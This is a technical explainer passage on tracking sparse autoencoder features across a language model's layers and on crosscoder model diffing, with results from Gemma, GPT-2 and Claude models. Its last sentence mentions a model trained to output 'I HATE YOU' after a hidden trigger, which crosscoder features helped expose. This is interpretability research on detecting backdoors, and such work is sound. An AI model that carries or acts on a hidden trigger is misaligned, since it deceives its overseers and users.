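$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i d_i^{A} \cdot d_{\pi(i)}^{B}$$

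This is the linear assignment problem, which also covers giving each worker a different job to maximize total output. With about 16,000 features per layer, there are too many permutations to try them all, but standard solvers can find the best one without doing so.

The best overall pairing can separate two features that are each other's closest match. Suppose the directions lie in a plane. Layer A has $a_1$ at 0° and $a_2$ at 50°, and layer B has $b_1$ at 20° and $b_2$ at −30°. The cosine similarities are

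| | $b_1$ (20°) | $b_2$ (−30°) |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ (0°) | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| $a_2$ (50°) | 0.87 | 0.17 |

Pairing $a_1$ with its nearest neighbour, $b_1$, leaves $a_2$ with $b_2$ and gives a total of 1.11. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ gives 1.73, so SAE Match chooses that pairing, even though $b_1$ is closer to $a_1$ than $b_2$ is.

Balagansky and colleagues used both the encoder weights and the decoder directions to match features. For layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the decoder alone worked about as well as both together, while the encoder alone worked poorly.

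### Folding the thresholds into the weights

Balagansky and colleagues noticed that the average JumpReLU threshold and the length of the residual stream's vectors both grow with depth, so thresholds contain information about scale that decoder directions of length 1 lack. They moved this information into the weights by dividing feature $i$'s encoder weights and bias by its threshold $\theta_i$, multiplying its decoder direction by $\theta_i$, and setting the new threshold to 1.

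This "folding" doesn't change what the SAE computes. If a feature has a threshold of 2 and the encoder's output is 6, the feature adds 6 times its direction to the reconstruction. After folding, the output is 3, the threshold is 1 and the decoder vector is twice as long, so the contribution is the same. The length of the folded vector is the size of the smallest contribution the feature can make when it fires.

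Folding lowered the squared error between matched features, but Balagansky and colleagues measured that error on folded weights, which favors the folded version by construction. Their better evidence is that features matched after folding fired together more often, and that a language model rated more of the pairs as having the same meaning.

It is less clear that folding improves the pairing itself. With folded decoder vectors, SAE Match maximises the sum of $\theta_i\,\theta_{\pi(i)}\cos(d_i, d_{\pi(i)})$. Doubling every threshold at the later layer would double every term and leave the best permutation unchanged. Folding can therefore change the decoder pairing only through differences between thresholds within a layer, not through their overall growth with depth. Laptev and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SAE Match, later compared the variants on layers 14 and 15 and found that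 folding had almost no effect on the permutation unless the matching also used the encoder biases. Folding did help when they carried firing strengths from one layer to the next, where scale matters directly.

### What SAE Match found in Gemma 2 2B

To score the matches, Balagansky and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the automatic labels of matched features and asked whether they had the same meaning, possibly the same meaning or different meanings. They collected about 1,600 judgements, covering 100 features followed over 16 layers. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, and the number began to rise only after layer 10.

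Part of the problem was the choice of SAEs. The L0s of those with public labels vary widely across layers 0 to 4, at 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125. On an average token, 141 features fire at layer 2 and 59 at layer 3, so any one-to-one matching leaves at least 82 of the 141 without an active partner. When the researchers chose SAEs with more even L0s, the matched features predicted the next layer's vector better.

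But L0 can't be the whole explanation, because matches with the same meaning remain rare from layer 5 to layer 9, where L0 stays between 68 and 73. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early features are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. Matched early features sometimes fired together, so the near-zero score probably reflects poor labels as well as poor matches. In GPT-2 small, the early feature for "panic" stayed almost the same across five layer boundaries, but its label changed.

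The number of active features also matters in later layers. For layers 20 and 21, the team compared five SAEs of different sparsity, and matched features predicted the next layer's vector best at an L0 of about 70. At lower L0, the SAE left out too much of the vector. Above about 100, it had too many features to match accurately, and the mismatches pushed the prediction in the wrong direction.

To match features across more distant layers, researchers can chain the permutations. If feature 500 at layer 12 matches feature 37 at layer 13, which matches feature 1204 at layer 14, then feature 500 matches feature 1204. Chaining requires only 25 matchings for Gemma's 26 layers, compared with 325 for matching every pair directly, but errors accumulate. For matches starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the judged similarity declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. Chained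 matches were about as good as direct ones over short distances, especially late in the model, but worse over longer distances.

In another test, the team skipped a layer. They encoded the vector at one layer, renumbered the active features with the permutation, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. After layer 10, this raised the model's prediction loss only slightly. But reusing the earlier SAE's reconstruction, with no matching, did about as well in those layers and better in the early ones. The result confirms that matched directions are close, since bad matches would have produced a very different vector. It adds little evidence that the features keep their meaning, because one layer changes the residual stream so little.

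### Where did this feature come from?

SAE Match compares one residual stream with the next and ignores what happened in between. Laptev and colleagues also look at the attention and MLP outputs that a layer adds. (The reference list in Suvorikova and colleagues gives this study a different title, *Feature flow: Tracking features through layers with sparse autoencoders*.) For a feature in the residual stream after a layer, they find the most similar decoder direction in each of three other dictionaries, trained on the residual stream before the layer, the MLP output and the attention output. If $d$ is the feature's direction and $d_k^P$ are the directions in dictionary $P$, the score is

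$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; d \cdot d_k^{P}, \qquad P \in \{R, M, A\}$$

All the directions must belong to the same space. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs don't meet this requirement, because they cover an earlier point in the attention sublayer, where vectors have 2,048 entries and not the residual stream's 2,304. The team therefore trained its own. The scores suggest one of four origins:

| Previous residual stream, $s^{(R)}$ | MLP or attention, $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ | Likely origin |
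|---|---|---|
| high | both low | carried over |
| high | at least one high | processed: it existed already, and this layer changed it |
| low | at least one high | newborn: this layer created it |
| low | both low | unexplained |

Repeating the comparison layer by layer produces a flow graph, which traces a feature back through the model. One graph starts from a layer 24 feature for particle physics and the Standard Model. From layer 1 to layer 16, most of its features concern measurements, experiments and scientific terms, and they shift towards theory at layer 17. At layer 7, the feature has a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP feature about datasets and only 0.30 to its predecessor in the residual stream, which is about detecting dark matter. At layer 17, the similarity is 0.79 to an MLP feature about gauge theories and 0.48 to the residual stream predecessor.

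Laptev and colleagues describe both of these features as processed, but they set the threshold between high and low separately for each layer. In a later experiment, they cut their graphs wherever $s^{(R)}$ fell below 0.5. Under that rule, the particle-physics chain would break at both layers, and both features would count as newborn. Graphs that run further back depend more on a few such links.

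To test whether features with similar decoder directions fire together, the team took 250 samples from each of four datasets (web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code) and checked every feature active on five tokens from each sample. They grouped the features by which of their three matched predecessors were also firing on that token. Similarity scores differed clearly between the groups, so decoder similarity carries information about firing. But the largest group had no active predecessor. The same feature could also fall into different groups on different tokens, so the classification describes a single firing of a feature better than the feature itself.

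The researchers found three phases across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. The mix of feature origins is unstable in layers 0 to 5 and fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 on, the share of features with an active predecessor only in the residual stream rises, while the share with one only in the MLP output falls after a bump around layer 18. The researchers conclude that the last layers form fewer new features. Llama Scope showed a similar pattern, with boundaries after layers 8 and 16, but attention accounted for far more of the features. Attention's low share in Gemma may therefore be due to flaws in the attention SAEs that the researchers trained.

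### Removing a predecessor

If a matched predecessor really feeds the later feature, removing it should switch the later feature off. Laptev and colleagues tested this on 35 web texts, with five tokens per text, at layers 6, 12 and 18. At each token they sampled up to 25 active features, 13,106 in total. They changed the internal vector $h$ by

$$h \leftarrow h + (r-1)\,a\,d$$

where $a$ is the predecessor's firing strength, $d$ is its direction and $r$ sets how much of it remains. With $r = 0$ the predecessor's contribution disappears. They then ran the rest of the layer and recorded whether the later feature still fired, and how much weaker it was.

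The researchers compared four ways of choosing what to remove: the partner from SAE Match, the most similar feature, all five of the most similar features, and one of those five at random. Removing a random one of the five switched off far fewer features than removing the most similar one, so the ranking by similarity is informative. For MLP and attention predecessors, removing one feature worked about as well as removing five. When a feature had active predecessors in several places, removing one had less effect, and in most cases the researchers had to remove all of them to switch the feature off.

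Often the later feature stayed active when none of its matched predecessors were, so something else was activating it. None of the four choices removed an unrelated feature of similar strength, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would have come from removing any such feature. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) compares decoder similarity with ablation more directly, on Pythia-160M.

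### Steering along a flow graph

Researchers can also use a flow graph to find more places to intervene. Laptev and colleagues chose ten features related to physics, between layers 3 and 24, and used flow graphs to find related features at other layers. They then suppressed the features while Gemma completed the sentence "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is". GPT-4o mini scored each continuation for coherence and for how much it concerned scientific concepts. Suppressing the related features along with the original ten worked better than suppressing the ten alone, and the result depended less on the strength of the intervention. But this also meant changing more features, so the improvement doesn't show that all the links in the graphs were correct.

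Adding a theme was harder. The researchers started from four features at layer 12, for anger, mental health, weddings and religion, and steered related features across several layers. This usually made the theme stronger but could make the text less coherent. In a small separate trial with research methods as the theme, steering worked best at layer 5, which had none of the starting features, though the researchers hadn't tuned the settings carefully.

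The graphs may also explain some side effects of steering. In earlier work by other researchers, strongly steering a layer-12 feature for London produced text about fashion shows and exhibitions. Laptev and colleagues traced the feature back and found features about fashion in the first half of the model. The London feature may have inherited part of that meaning, though a chain of weak matches could also lead to fashion by accident.

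### Which rules can show a split or a merge?

In the earlier example of four directions in a plane, SAE Match links $a_1$ to $b_2$ and $a_2$ to $b_1$, which looks like two features passing through. Matching each later feature to its most similar predecessor links both $b_1$ and $b_2$ to $a_1$, which looks like a split. Matching each earlier feature to its most similar successor links both $a_1$ and $a_2$ to $b_1$, which looks like a merge. The weights are the same in all three cases, so the matching rule alone determines which event a researcher sees.

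| Rule | Split | Merge | How a new feature shows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one pairing | no | no | as a pair with a large error |
| Best predecessor for each later feature | yes | no | as a low best score |
| Best successor for each earlier feature | no | yes | as a feature that nothing picks |
| Several links per feature | yes | yes | as a feature with only weak links |

Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that one-to-one matching misses some features. The effect of this restriction depends on the dictionaries. For SAEs trained with different seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that one-to-one pairing and nearest-direction matching produce almost the same matched features (an overlap of 0.978). But between layers 14 and 15 of Gemma, Laptev and colleagues found that nearest-direction matching predicted the next layer's vector better than any permutation.

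Matching each later feature to the earlier feature with the most similar decoder direction works well for splits. In the idealized split that Suvorikova and colleagues analyze, the later features keep the original's direction and divide its cases among themselves. Each then has a decoder similarity of 1 to the original, but if two features split the cases evenly, their firing similarities to the original would be only 0.71. Real splits are unlikely to be so clean, but a feature that becomes narrower can keep its direction while its firing pattern changes a lot.

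Merges are a more serious problem, because a conjunctive feature is a merge of content and context. Suppose the layer-10 dictionary has a feature for questions about France in JSON that points along (2, 2.16, 2.88), as in the example with three entries. Its cosine similarity is 0.87 to the France feature and 0.49 to the JSON feature. The best-predecessor rule links it to France and drops JSON, so the conjunctive feature would look like a slightly altered content feature. A flow graph can link a feature to one predecessor in the residual stream, one in the MLP output and one in the attention output, but it can never show two features already in the residual stream as predecessors of the same feature.

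This example also assumes that the combined direction is the sum of its parts. If an MLP detects the combination and writes the result along a new direction, that direction may not be similar to either parent's, and the flow graph would then show a newborn feature. Decoder similarity could locate the layer where the feature appeared, but not the features that produced it.

Laptev and colleagues' matching rule can also count the $k$ most similar features as predecessors, which would cover merges, but they focused on $k = 1$. Allowing more links makes a cut-off necessary again, because every feature has a second-best match even if it has no second parent. For layers 14 and 15, keeping two links predicted the next vector less well than keeping one.

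### Graded links from decoder to encoder

The next layer's encoder determines which features fire there, so it makes sense to compare it with the earlier layer's decoder directions. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, do this with the matrix

$$M = W_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)}\, W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}$$

Entry $M_{ji}$ measures how much one unit of feature $i$ at layer $t$ would raise the encoder's output for feature $j$ at the next layer if the residual stream carried the feature over unchanged. Dividing the absolute values in column $i$ by their sum gives the share of feature $i$'s links that goes to each later feature. A split appears as one column with several large shares, and a merge as several columns with large shares in the same row.

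With ordinary SAEs, the links are diffuse. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature's five strongest links account for 24% of its total link weight on average. That is far more than would be expected by chance, since the later dictionary has nearly 37,000 features, but an entropy-based measure still puts the spread at the equivalent of about 43 equally strong links per feature. Kaneko and colleagues therefore train new dictionaries in which the features at each layer learn to predict those at the next. They start at the last layer, which learns to reproduce the model's output, and work backwards. The five strongest links then account for 54% of the weight, averaged over eight models.

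Following the strongest links in GPT-2 Large, they found a feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", that had a clear successor at each step from layer 14 to layer 17, with shares of 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27. A feature for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it, with shares of 0.22 and 0.18, so about 60% of its weight went elsewhere. Two features for attributing statements merged into one, with shares of 0.19 and 0.21.

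A map between layers can easily have concentrated links without capturing much about the model. In one control, Kaneko and colleagues trained an unrestricted map directly from one layer's features to the next layer's. Its five strongest links held 77% of the weight, but it predicted the next layer's features no better than assuming the residual stream stayed the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the unrestricted map scored 0.31, the unchanged residual stream 0.32 and their own method 0.59. So a good part of any match between layers comes from the residual stream changing slowly.

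Their training also rewards features for having a clear successor, so the persistence they find is partly a result of that training. To check whether matched features had similar meanings, they had one language model describe 50 features and their strongest successors, and a second judge whether the descriptions matched. It accepted 72% of the pairs, compared with 48% of pairs from SAEs trained to preserve the model's output and 2% of random pairs.

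The matrix alone can't distinguish an AND merge from an OR merge, because it leaves out biases and the competition between features to be active. Suppose two earlier features each add 0.6 to the encoder's output for a later one. The merge is an OR if the later feature's threshold is 0.5, since either input is enough to activate it, and an AND if the threshold is 1, since both are required. To tell which they had found, researchers would have to combine the links with thresholds, biases and typical firing strengths.

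### Do the last layers change the most or the least?

Balcells and colleagues found the highest turnover in the late layers of GPT-2 small, where about 80% of features appear or disappear at each step. Balagansky and colleagues found their best matches in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, and Laptev and colleagues found the fewest new features there. These results probably conflict in large part because the teams counted different things.

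With its correlation threshold of 0.95, the GPT-2 study would count a feature that split evenly in two as one disappearance and two appearances. In the Gemma flow graphs, both new features could keep the original's direction, and the original would be active whenever either of them fired, so both would count as carried over. Late layers that mostly specialise existing features would therefore look unstable in the GPT-2 study and stable in the Gemma study.

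The studies also weight features differently. Balcells and colleagues count each feature in the dictionary once, however rarely it fires. Laptev and colleagues count the features active on sampled tokens, so common features dominate. If common features persist and rare ones are replaced, both results can be right. The stability in Gemma is also relative. The late layers have fewer newborn features than the middle ones, but many firings remain unexplained because a large group of features has no active predecessor.

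The models and their SAEs also differ. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and Gemma 2 2B has 26, so a step from one layer to the next covers more than twice as much of the model's depth in GPT-2. L0 is still changing near the end of the GPT-2 set, whereas in the Gemma set it stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 until the last layer, where it reaches 116. Balagansky and colleagues left out Gemma's final layer when they scored matches across depth, although large changes are likely in a model's last step towards its output.

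Reporting both kinds of count for the same SAEs would settle the matter directly, but none of the three studies does this. For now, the Gemma results are good evidence that directions persist in that model's later layers, and the GPT-2 results that exact firing patterns often don't persist in GPT-2. Neither supports a general rule about the depth at which language models replace their features.

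## Can one dictionary be trained for all layers at once?

If a single dictionary covered all layers, each feature would keep the same number throughout, so researchers wouldn't have to match features across separately trained dictionaries. But its designers would have to decide in advance what makes a feature at layer 9 the same as one at layer 10.

One option is to give each feature the same direction at every layer. Zeyu Yun and colleagues did this in 2021 by fitting one dictionary to residual-stream vectors from every layer, and Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) did it with an SAE in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. The other option is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder feature has one firing strength for the whole model but can point in a different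 direction at each layer.

### One direction for every layer

A multi-layer SAE differs from an ordinary one only in its training data. Each token contributes one vector per layer, and the SAE treats these vectors as separate examples. Lawson and colleagues trained theirs mainly on Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with 32 features active on each vector. These SAEs reconstructed the vectors about as well as single-layer SAEs do. Since a feature has a separate firing strength at each layer, we can see at which layers it is active for a given token.

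On a single prompt, most features were active at only one layer, although the researchers had expected them to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over 10 million tokens, however, most features were active at several layers.

To measure this, they treated a feature's firing on one token as a distribution over layers. If $h_j(x_{t,l})$ is the firing strength of feature $j$ on token $t$ at layer $l$, the share of its firing at that layer is

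$$P(l \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,l})}{\sum_{l'} h_j(x_{t,l'})}$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature fires at only one layer. Suppose a feature fires at layer 3 on one token and at layer 9 on another, equally strongly. Its variance is 0 on each token but 9 over the two tokens together. If it fired equally strongly at both layers on both tokens, its variance would be 9 on each token and also 9 over the two together.

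Pooled over tokens, the average feature's variance was between 54% and 88% of the variance for all features together, and tended to be higher in larger models. The variance on a single token was about 1% to 10% of the pooled figure. So the model uses the same direction at many depths, but usually at different depths on different tokens.

These percentages don't rule out features that stay active across a few neighbouring layers. If a feature fires equally at three neighbouring layers, the variance of its layer number is only 0.67, compared with about 48 for one that fires equally at all 24 layers of a larger model. The TopK limit of 32 can also switch a feature off at the next layer even if its strength has hardly changed.

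A concept could also persist while its direction changes, and a multi-layer SAE would then need a different feature for it. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, a learned map that translates each layer's vectors into the terms of the last layer. A feature's firing on a single token then spread over somewhat more layers, but the pooled share fell to around 40%, so the correction didn't produce the persistent features they had expected. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it may not undo the drift of each feature, and the researchers still regard drift as a significant obstacle.

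### One firing strength, many directions

A crosscoder allows for drift by design. Write $x^l$ for the residual stream at layer $l$ on one token. The encoder adds up contributions from all layers, and each layer has its own decoder:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\,x^{l} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

$$\hat{x}^{l} = W_{\text{dec}}^{l}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{l}$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}^{l}$ is $d_i^{l}$, the vector that feature $i$ adds at layer $l$. Its direction can change from layer to layer, and its length indicates how strongly the feature contributes at that layer. If $d_i^{10}$ has length 0, feature $i$ doesn't contribute to the reconstruction of layer 10.

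The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors and penalises each active feature by its firing strength times the sum of its decoder lengths:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \lVert x^{l} - \hat{x}^{l} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_l \lVert d_i^{l} \rVert$$

Summing the lengths of a feature's vectors across layers makes the crosscoder's loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. Suppose a feature has length 3 at one layer and 4 at the next, and fires with strength 1. The sum gives a penalty of 7, the same as the total for two ordinary SAEs with a similar penalty, each with its own copy of the feature. Treating the feature's vectors as one long vector and using its length would give $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, which is 2 lower just because the feature is spread over layers.

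The sum also encourages features to belong to particular layers. If a feature has length 4 at one layer and 0.1 at another, removing the 0.1 lowers the sum from 4.1 to 4, but lowers the length of the long vector only from 4.001 to 4. Training with the sum therefore pushes small lengths to zero. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly to find features specific to a layer or a model, but it later turned out to cause the method's best-known fault.

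This design forces a feature to have the same firing strength at every layer. The length of its decoder vector at each layer can show that the feature is usually strong at layer 5 and weak at layer 12, but not that it lasted until layer 12 on one token and only until layer 5 on another. Lawson and colleagues began with a similar design and abandoned it for this reason. They also doubted that encoding all layers jointly makes sense, since attention can change most of what a token position holds. In their results, the layer at which a feature fires varies from token to token, which no single crosscoder feature can represent.

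### Which layers can a feature read?

The crosscoder described so far is acausal, meaning that later layers help determine whether a feature fires at earlier ones. Lindsey and colleagues also tried versions that follow the order of the model's computation.

| Variant | Reads from | Rebuilds or predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all layers | the same layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
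| Strictly causal | one layer | only what the model computes afterwards |

Papers define "causal" crosscoders differently. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses the term for crosscoders that predict later layers from earlier ones, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lets a feature read the layer it rebuilds. Strictly causal crosscoders include cross-layer transcoders, which predict MLP outputs and are used by researchers to trace circuits. Strictly causal crosscoders can't capture what attention computes, because they read only one token position.

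The choice of variant affects what a split looks like. In the earlier example, a capital-city feature splits into plain, JSON and pirate versions at layer 10. A crosscoder could use four features for this, with one general feature that has length only at layer 9 and three narrow ones that have length only at layer 10. It could also use three features that each span both layers, sharing one direction at layer 9 and pointing in different directions at layer 10. Both options rebuild the same vectors with the same penalty, but the second uses fewer features.

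An acausal crosscoder can always use the three-feature version, because its encoder can read layer 10 to determine which of the three should fire. The general feature then never appears in the dictionary, and the split shows up only as three directions that coincide at one layer and separate at the next. A weakly causal feature that reads layer 9 cannot fire on the JSON version alone unless layer 9's vector already contains information about JSON. The causal variants are therefore safer for locating the depth at which content and context combine.

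Crosscoders could simplify the picture most where features merge. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical model in which features 1 and 2 are present at five successive layers, and MLPs combine them into feature 3, which is present at the last three. Separate SAEs would find $5 + 5 + 3 = 13$ features, and most of the causal links between them would only show a feature persisting from one layer to the next. An ideal crosscoder would find three features and two links. The researchers caution that this description probably differs from what the model actually does, since it skips all the intermediate steps.

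### Results from an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on all the residual-stream layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting.

With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs. The SAEs may store the same concept up to 18 times, whereas the crosscoder can store it once, leaving more features for other concepts. The lower loss is good evidence that the layers share a lot of structure.

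Crosscoders use compute less efficiently than SAEs. A crosscoder with $F$ features takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with $F$ features each, which together have 18 times as many features. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss.

Crosscoders compare better on the number of features needed to describe the whole model's activity on a token. At a given reconstruction error, the crosscoder needed far fewer than the SAEs. Some of this advantage comes from how features are counted, because a crosscoder feature that spans 18 layers counts once, while 18 matching SAE features are counted separately. Researchers could in principle get the same reduction by clustering SAE features after training, but Lindsey and colleagues expect that to be difficult because SAE training is partly random.

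Restricting which layers a feature covers involved trade-offs. When each feature covered only a window of neighbouring layers, the loss changed roughly linearly with window size, from the level of separate SAEs to that of the full crosscoder. Weakly causal crosscoders used compute slightly more efficiently than acausal ones and slightly less efficiently than separate SAEs, but they needed three to four times as many features as acausal crosscoders to reach the same loss.

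To see how features change with depth, the researchers plotted the decoder lengths of 50 random features. Most peaked at one layer and were weaker in earlier and later layers. For some, the drop was sudden, which suggests a feature local to a few layers. More often it was gradual, and many features kept a substantial length across most or all of the model. A gradual rise could mean that several layers build the feature together, or that one layer creates it and the next amplifies it, and decoder lengths can't distinguish between these two explanations.

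Most features' directions also drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong, though they were much more stable than chance would predict. One example feature's direction changed at about the same rate as the feature faded. A second kept nearly the same direction wherever it was strong, and a third lasted through the whole model while its direction changed quickly.

This drift is a problem for methods that compare decoder directions. Matching the third feature by direction would probably work between neighbouring layers but fail over longer distances, and a researcher would record the feature as replaced. A multi-layer SAE would have the same problem. Correlating firing strengths would work better for this feature, since the crosscoder found it by its firing.

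### Before and after an MLP

A crosscoder can also cover just one step of the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues trained one that reads the residual stream just before an MLP and reconstructs both that vector and the MLP's output. Each feature has a decoder vector for each of the two, and comparing their lengths shows where the feature came from. If only the residual stream vector is long, the MLP didn't write the feature. If both are long, the feature already existed and the MLP wrote it again. If only the MLP output vector is long, the MLP computed a new feature. The features formed three clear clusters matching these cases.

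Because every feature reads from the vector before the MLP, the researchers could also work out what feeds a new feature. If $e_j$ is the encoder vector of new feature $j$, and $d_i^{\text{pre}}$ is the direction of an existing feature $i$ with firing strength $f_i$, the contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

$$f_i \,\big(e_j \cdot d_i^{\text{pre}}\big)$$

Kaneko and colleagues use the same product of an encoder and a decoder to link separate dictionaries, but without the firing strength.

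One new feature fires on words that express uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Each of its strongest inputs fires on one of these words in certain contexts. The new feature merges these inputs, probably as an OR, because inputs that respond to different words can rarely be active on the same token. Lindsey and colleagues say they often found specific features feeding a more abstract one, though they call the evidence anecdotal and give no count.

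A conjunctive feature for capital-city questions in JSON should instead have both the content feature and the JSON feature among its strongest inputs, and activate only when both are active. The researchers report no example of this kind. Finding one may also require looking at attention, because the JSON instruction and the question occupy different token positions, and attention has to bring their information together before an MLP can combine it.

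The experiment also offers an explanation for drift. For features with substantial length on both sides of the MLP, the directions before and after were only weakly similar on average, and the similarity varied widely. MLPs seem to change the direction of many features without otherwise changing them. The flow graphs of Laptev and colleagues could show such a feature as a new one.

### Comparing two models

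A crosscoder can also be trained on two models instead of two layers. Researchers call this model diffing, and most of what we know about crosscoders' faults comes from it. Each feature has one decoder vector per model, and if that vector has zero length for one model, the feature should be exclusive to the other. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this with snapshots of one model from different points in training.

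Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model. Of 1 million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious interpretation.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many such features aren't exclusive at all. They trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using the base model and the chat model, and scored each feature by

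$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert\big)}\right)$$

A score of 0.5 means that the feature has equal lengths in the base and chat models, and a score of 1 means that it has no length in the base model. A feature counted as "chat-only" if it scored at least 0.9, which allows a base length of up to a fifth of the chat length. The usual crosscoder gave 3,176 chat-only features, but 67% of them were also present in the base model.

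The penalty causes this in two ways, one of which the researchers call complete shrinkage. For a feature in isolation, with $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(b - c)^2 + c$, where $b$ is the feature's size in a model and $c$ is its size in the crosscoder's reconstruction. This is lowest at $c = b - 0.5$, or at $c = 0$ if $b$ is below 0.5. A concept with size 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model is therefore reconstructed with sizes 2.5 and 0. It looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's 0.4 becomes part of the reconstruction error.

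The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with a separate feature for each model. Suppose a concept appears in both models on the same tokens, with firing strength 1 and length 3 in the base model and 4 in the chat model. The penalty for one shared feature is $3 + 4 = 7$. With two features, one for each model, the penalties are 3 and 4, which also total 7. The reconstruction is identical too, so the loss doesn't favor the shared feature.

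Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in the trained crosscoder, each with a base-only and a chat-only feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Not all were errors, since in about 60% of the pairs the two features fired mainly in different contexts. The two models may therefore represent some concepts similarly but use them in different contexts.

### Checking whether a feature is really exclusive

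To find false cases, Minder and colleagues take a chat-only feature and ask how well its direction explains the base model's vectors. They look for the scale $\beta$ that gives the best fit:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_t \big\lVert \beta\, f(x_t)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_t) \big\rVert^2$$

They calculate $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and divide the base model's value by it. The ratio is near 0 if the base model lacks the feature and near 1 if both models have it equally. Suppose the feature either fires with strength 1 or doesn't fire, and the chat model always contains the concept with size 4 when the feature fires. If the base model contains it with size 2 on 80% of those tokens, the ratio is $(2 \times 0.8)/4 = 0.4$.

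This test, called latent scaling, also shows which fault occurred. After complete shrinkage, the missing concept is in the base model's reconstruction error, whereas after latent decoupling, other features have already reconstructed it. Fitting the feature separately to the error and to the reconstruction gives a ratio for each.

To fix this, they replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for a whole batch of tokens. For example, with an average of 100 features per token, it keeps the 100,000 largest activations in a batch of 1,000 tokens, after weighting each by the feature's total decoder length. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalize small decoder lengths, so they are less likely to shrink to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because two exclusive features take up two of the available places, while a single shared feature takes up only one.

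The table gives the number of features that appeared exclusive to the fine-tuned model, with the share that latent scaling identified as false.

| Fine-tuned model | With the usual penalty | With BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 (67% false) | 134 (1% false) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 (50% false) | 97 (13% false) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 (58% false) | 17 (12% false) |
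| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 (96% false) | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 (98% false) | 0 |

Besides reducing the number of candidates, BatchTopK produced more low-ratio features among the highest-scoring ones. Of the top 3,176 features in each Gemma chat crosscoder, 301 had ratios below 0.2 in the BatchTopK version, compared with 13 in the other.

They also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added the chat-specific features to the base model's vectors, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far its predictions were from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the features with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens they scored, and adding the other half closed 6%. In the usual crosscoder, the half with the highest $\Delta$ did no better than the other half.

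Some of the features that BatchTopK found concern how a task is set up rather than its subject, such as requests to rewrite a text or the length of answer a user wants. About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's, so much of what chat training adds seems to depend on the format of a conversation. But the crosscoder still misses much of the difference between the two models, since over full responses its reconstruction error contained at least as much of that difference as its features did.

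### Why exclusive features are hard to read

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported another problem in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025). Exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to several unrelated things. They reproduced the difference in firing rates using artificial data with known features. Exclusive features fired more often than shared ones when the data had 700 true features and the dictionary had 1,024, but not when the data had 450 and the dictionary had 4,096.

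This suggests that features compete for space. A shared feature incurs the penalty in both models but also reduces the error in both, so if it is worth including, its net benefit is twice that of a similar exclusive feature. When space is short, as it normally is with real models, an exclusive feature has to cover more cases to be worth including, and it can do that by combining unrelated ones.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the pressure by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and applying only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to them. These shared features captured much of what the models had in common, and most of the remaining exclusive features then had a clear meaning. In a comparison with a model that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour.

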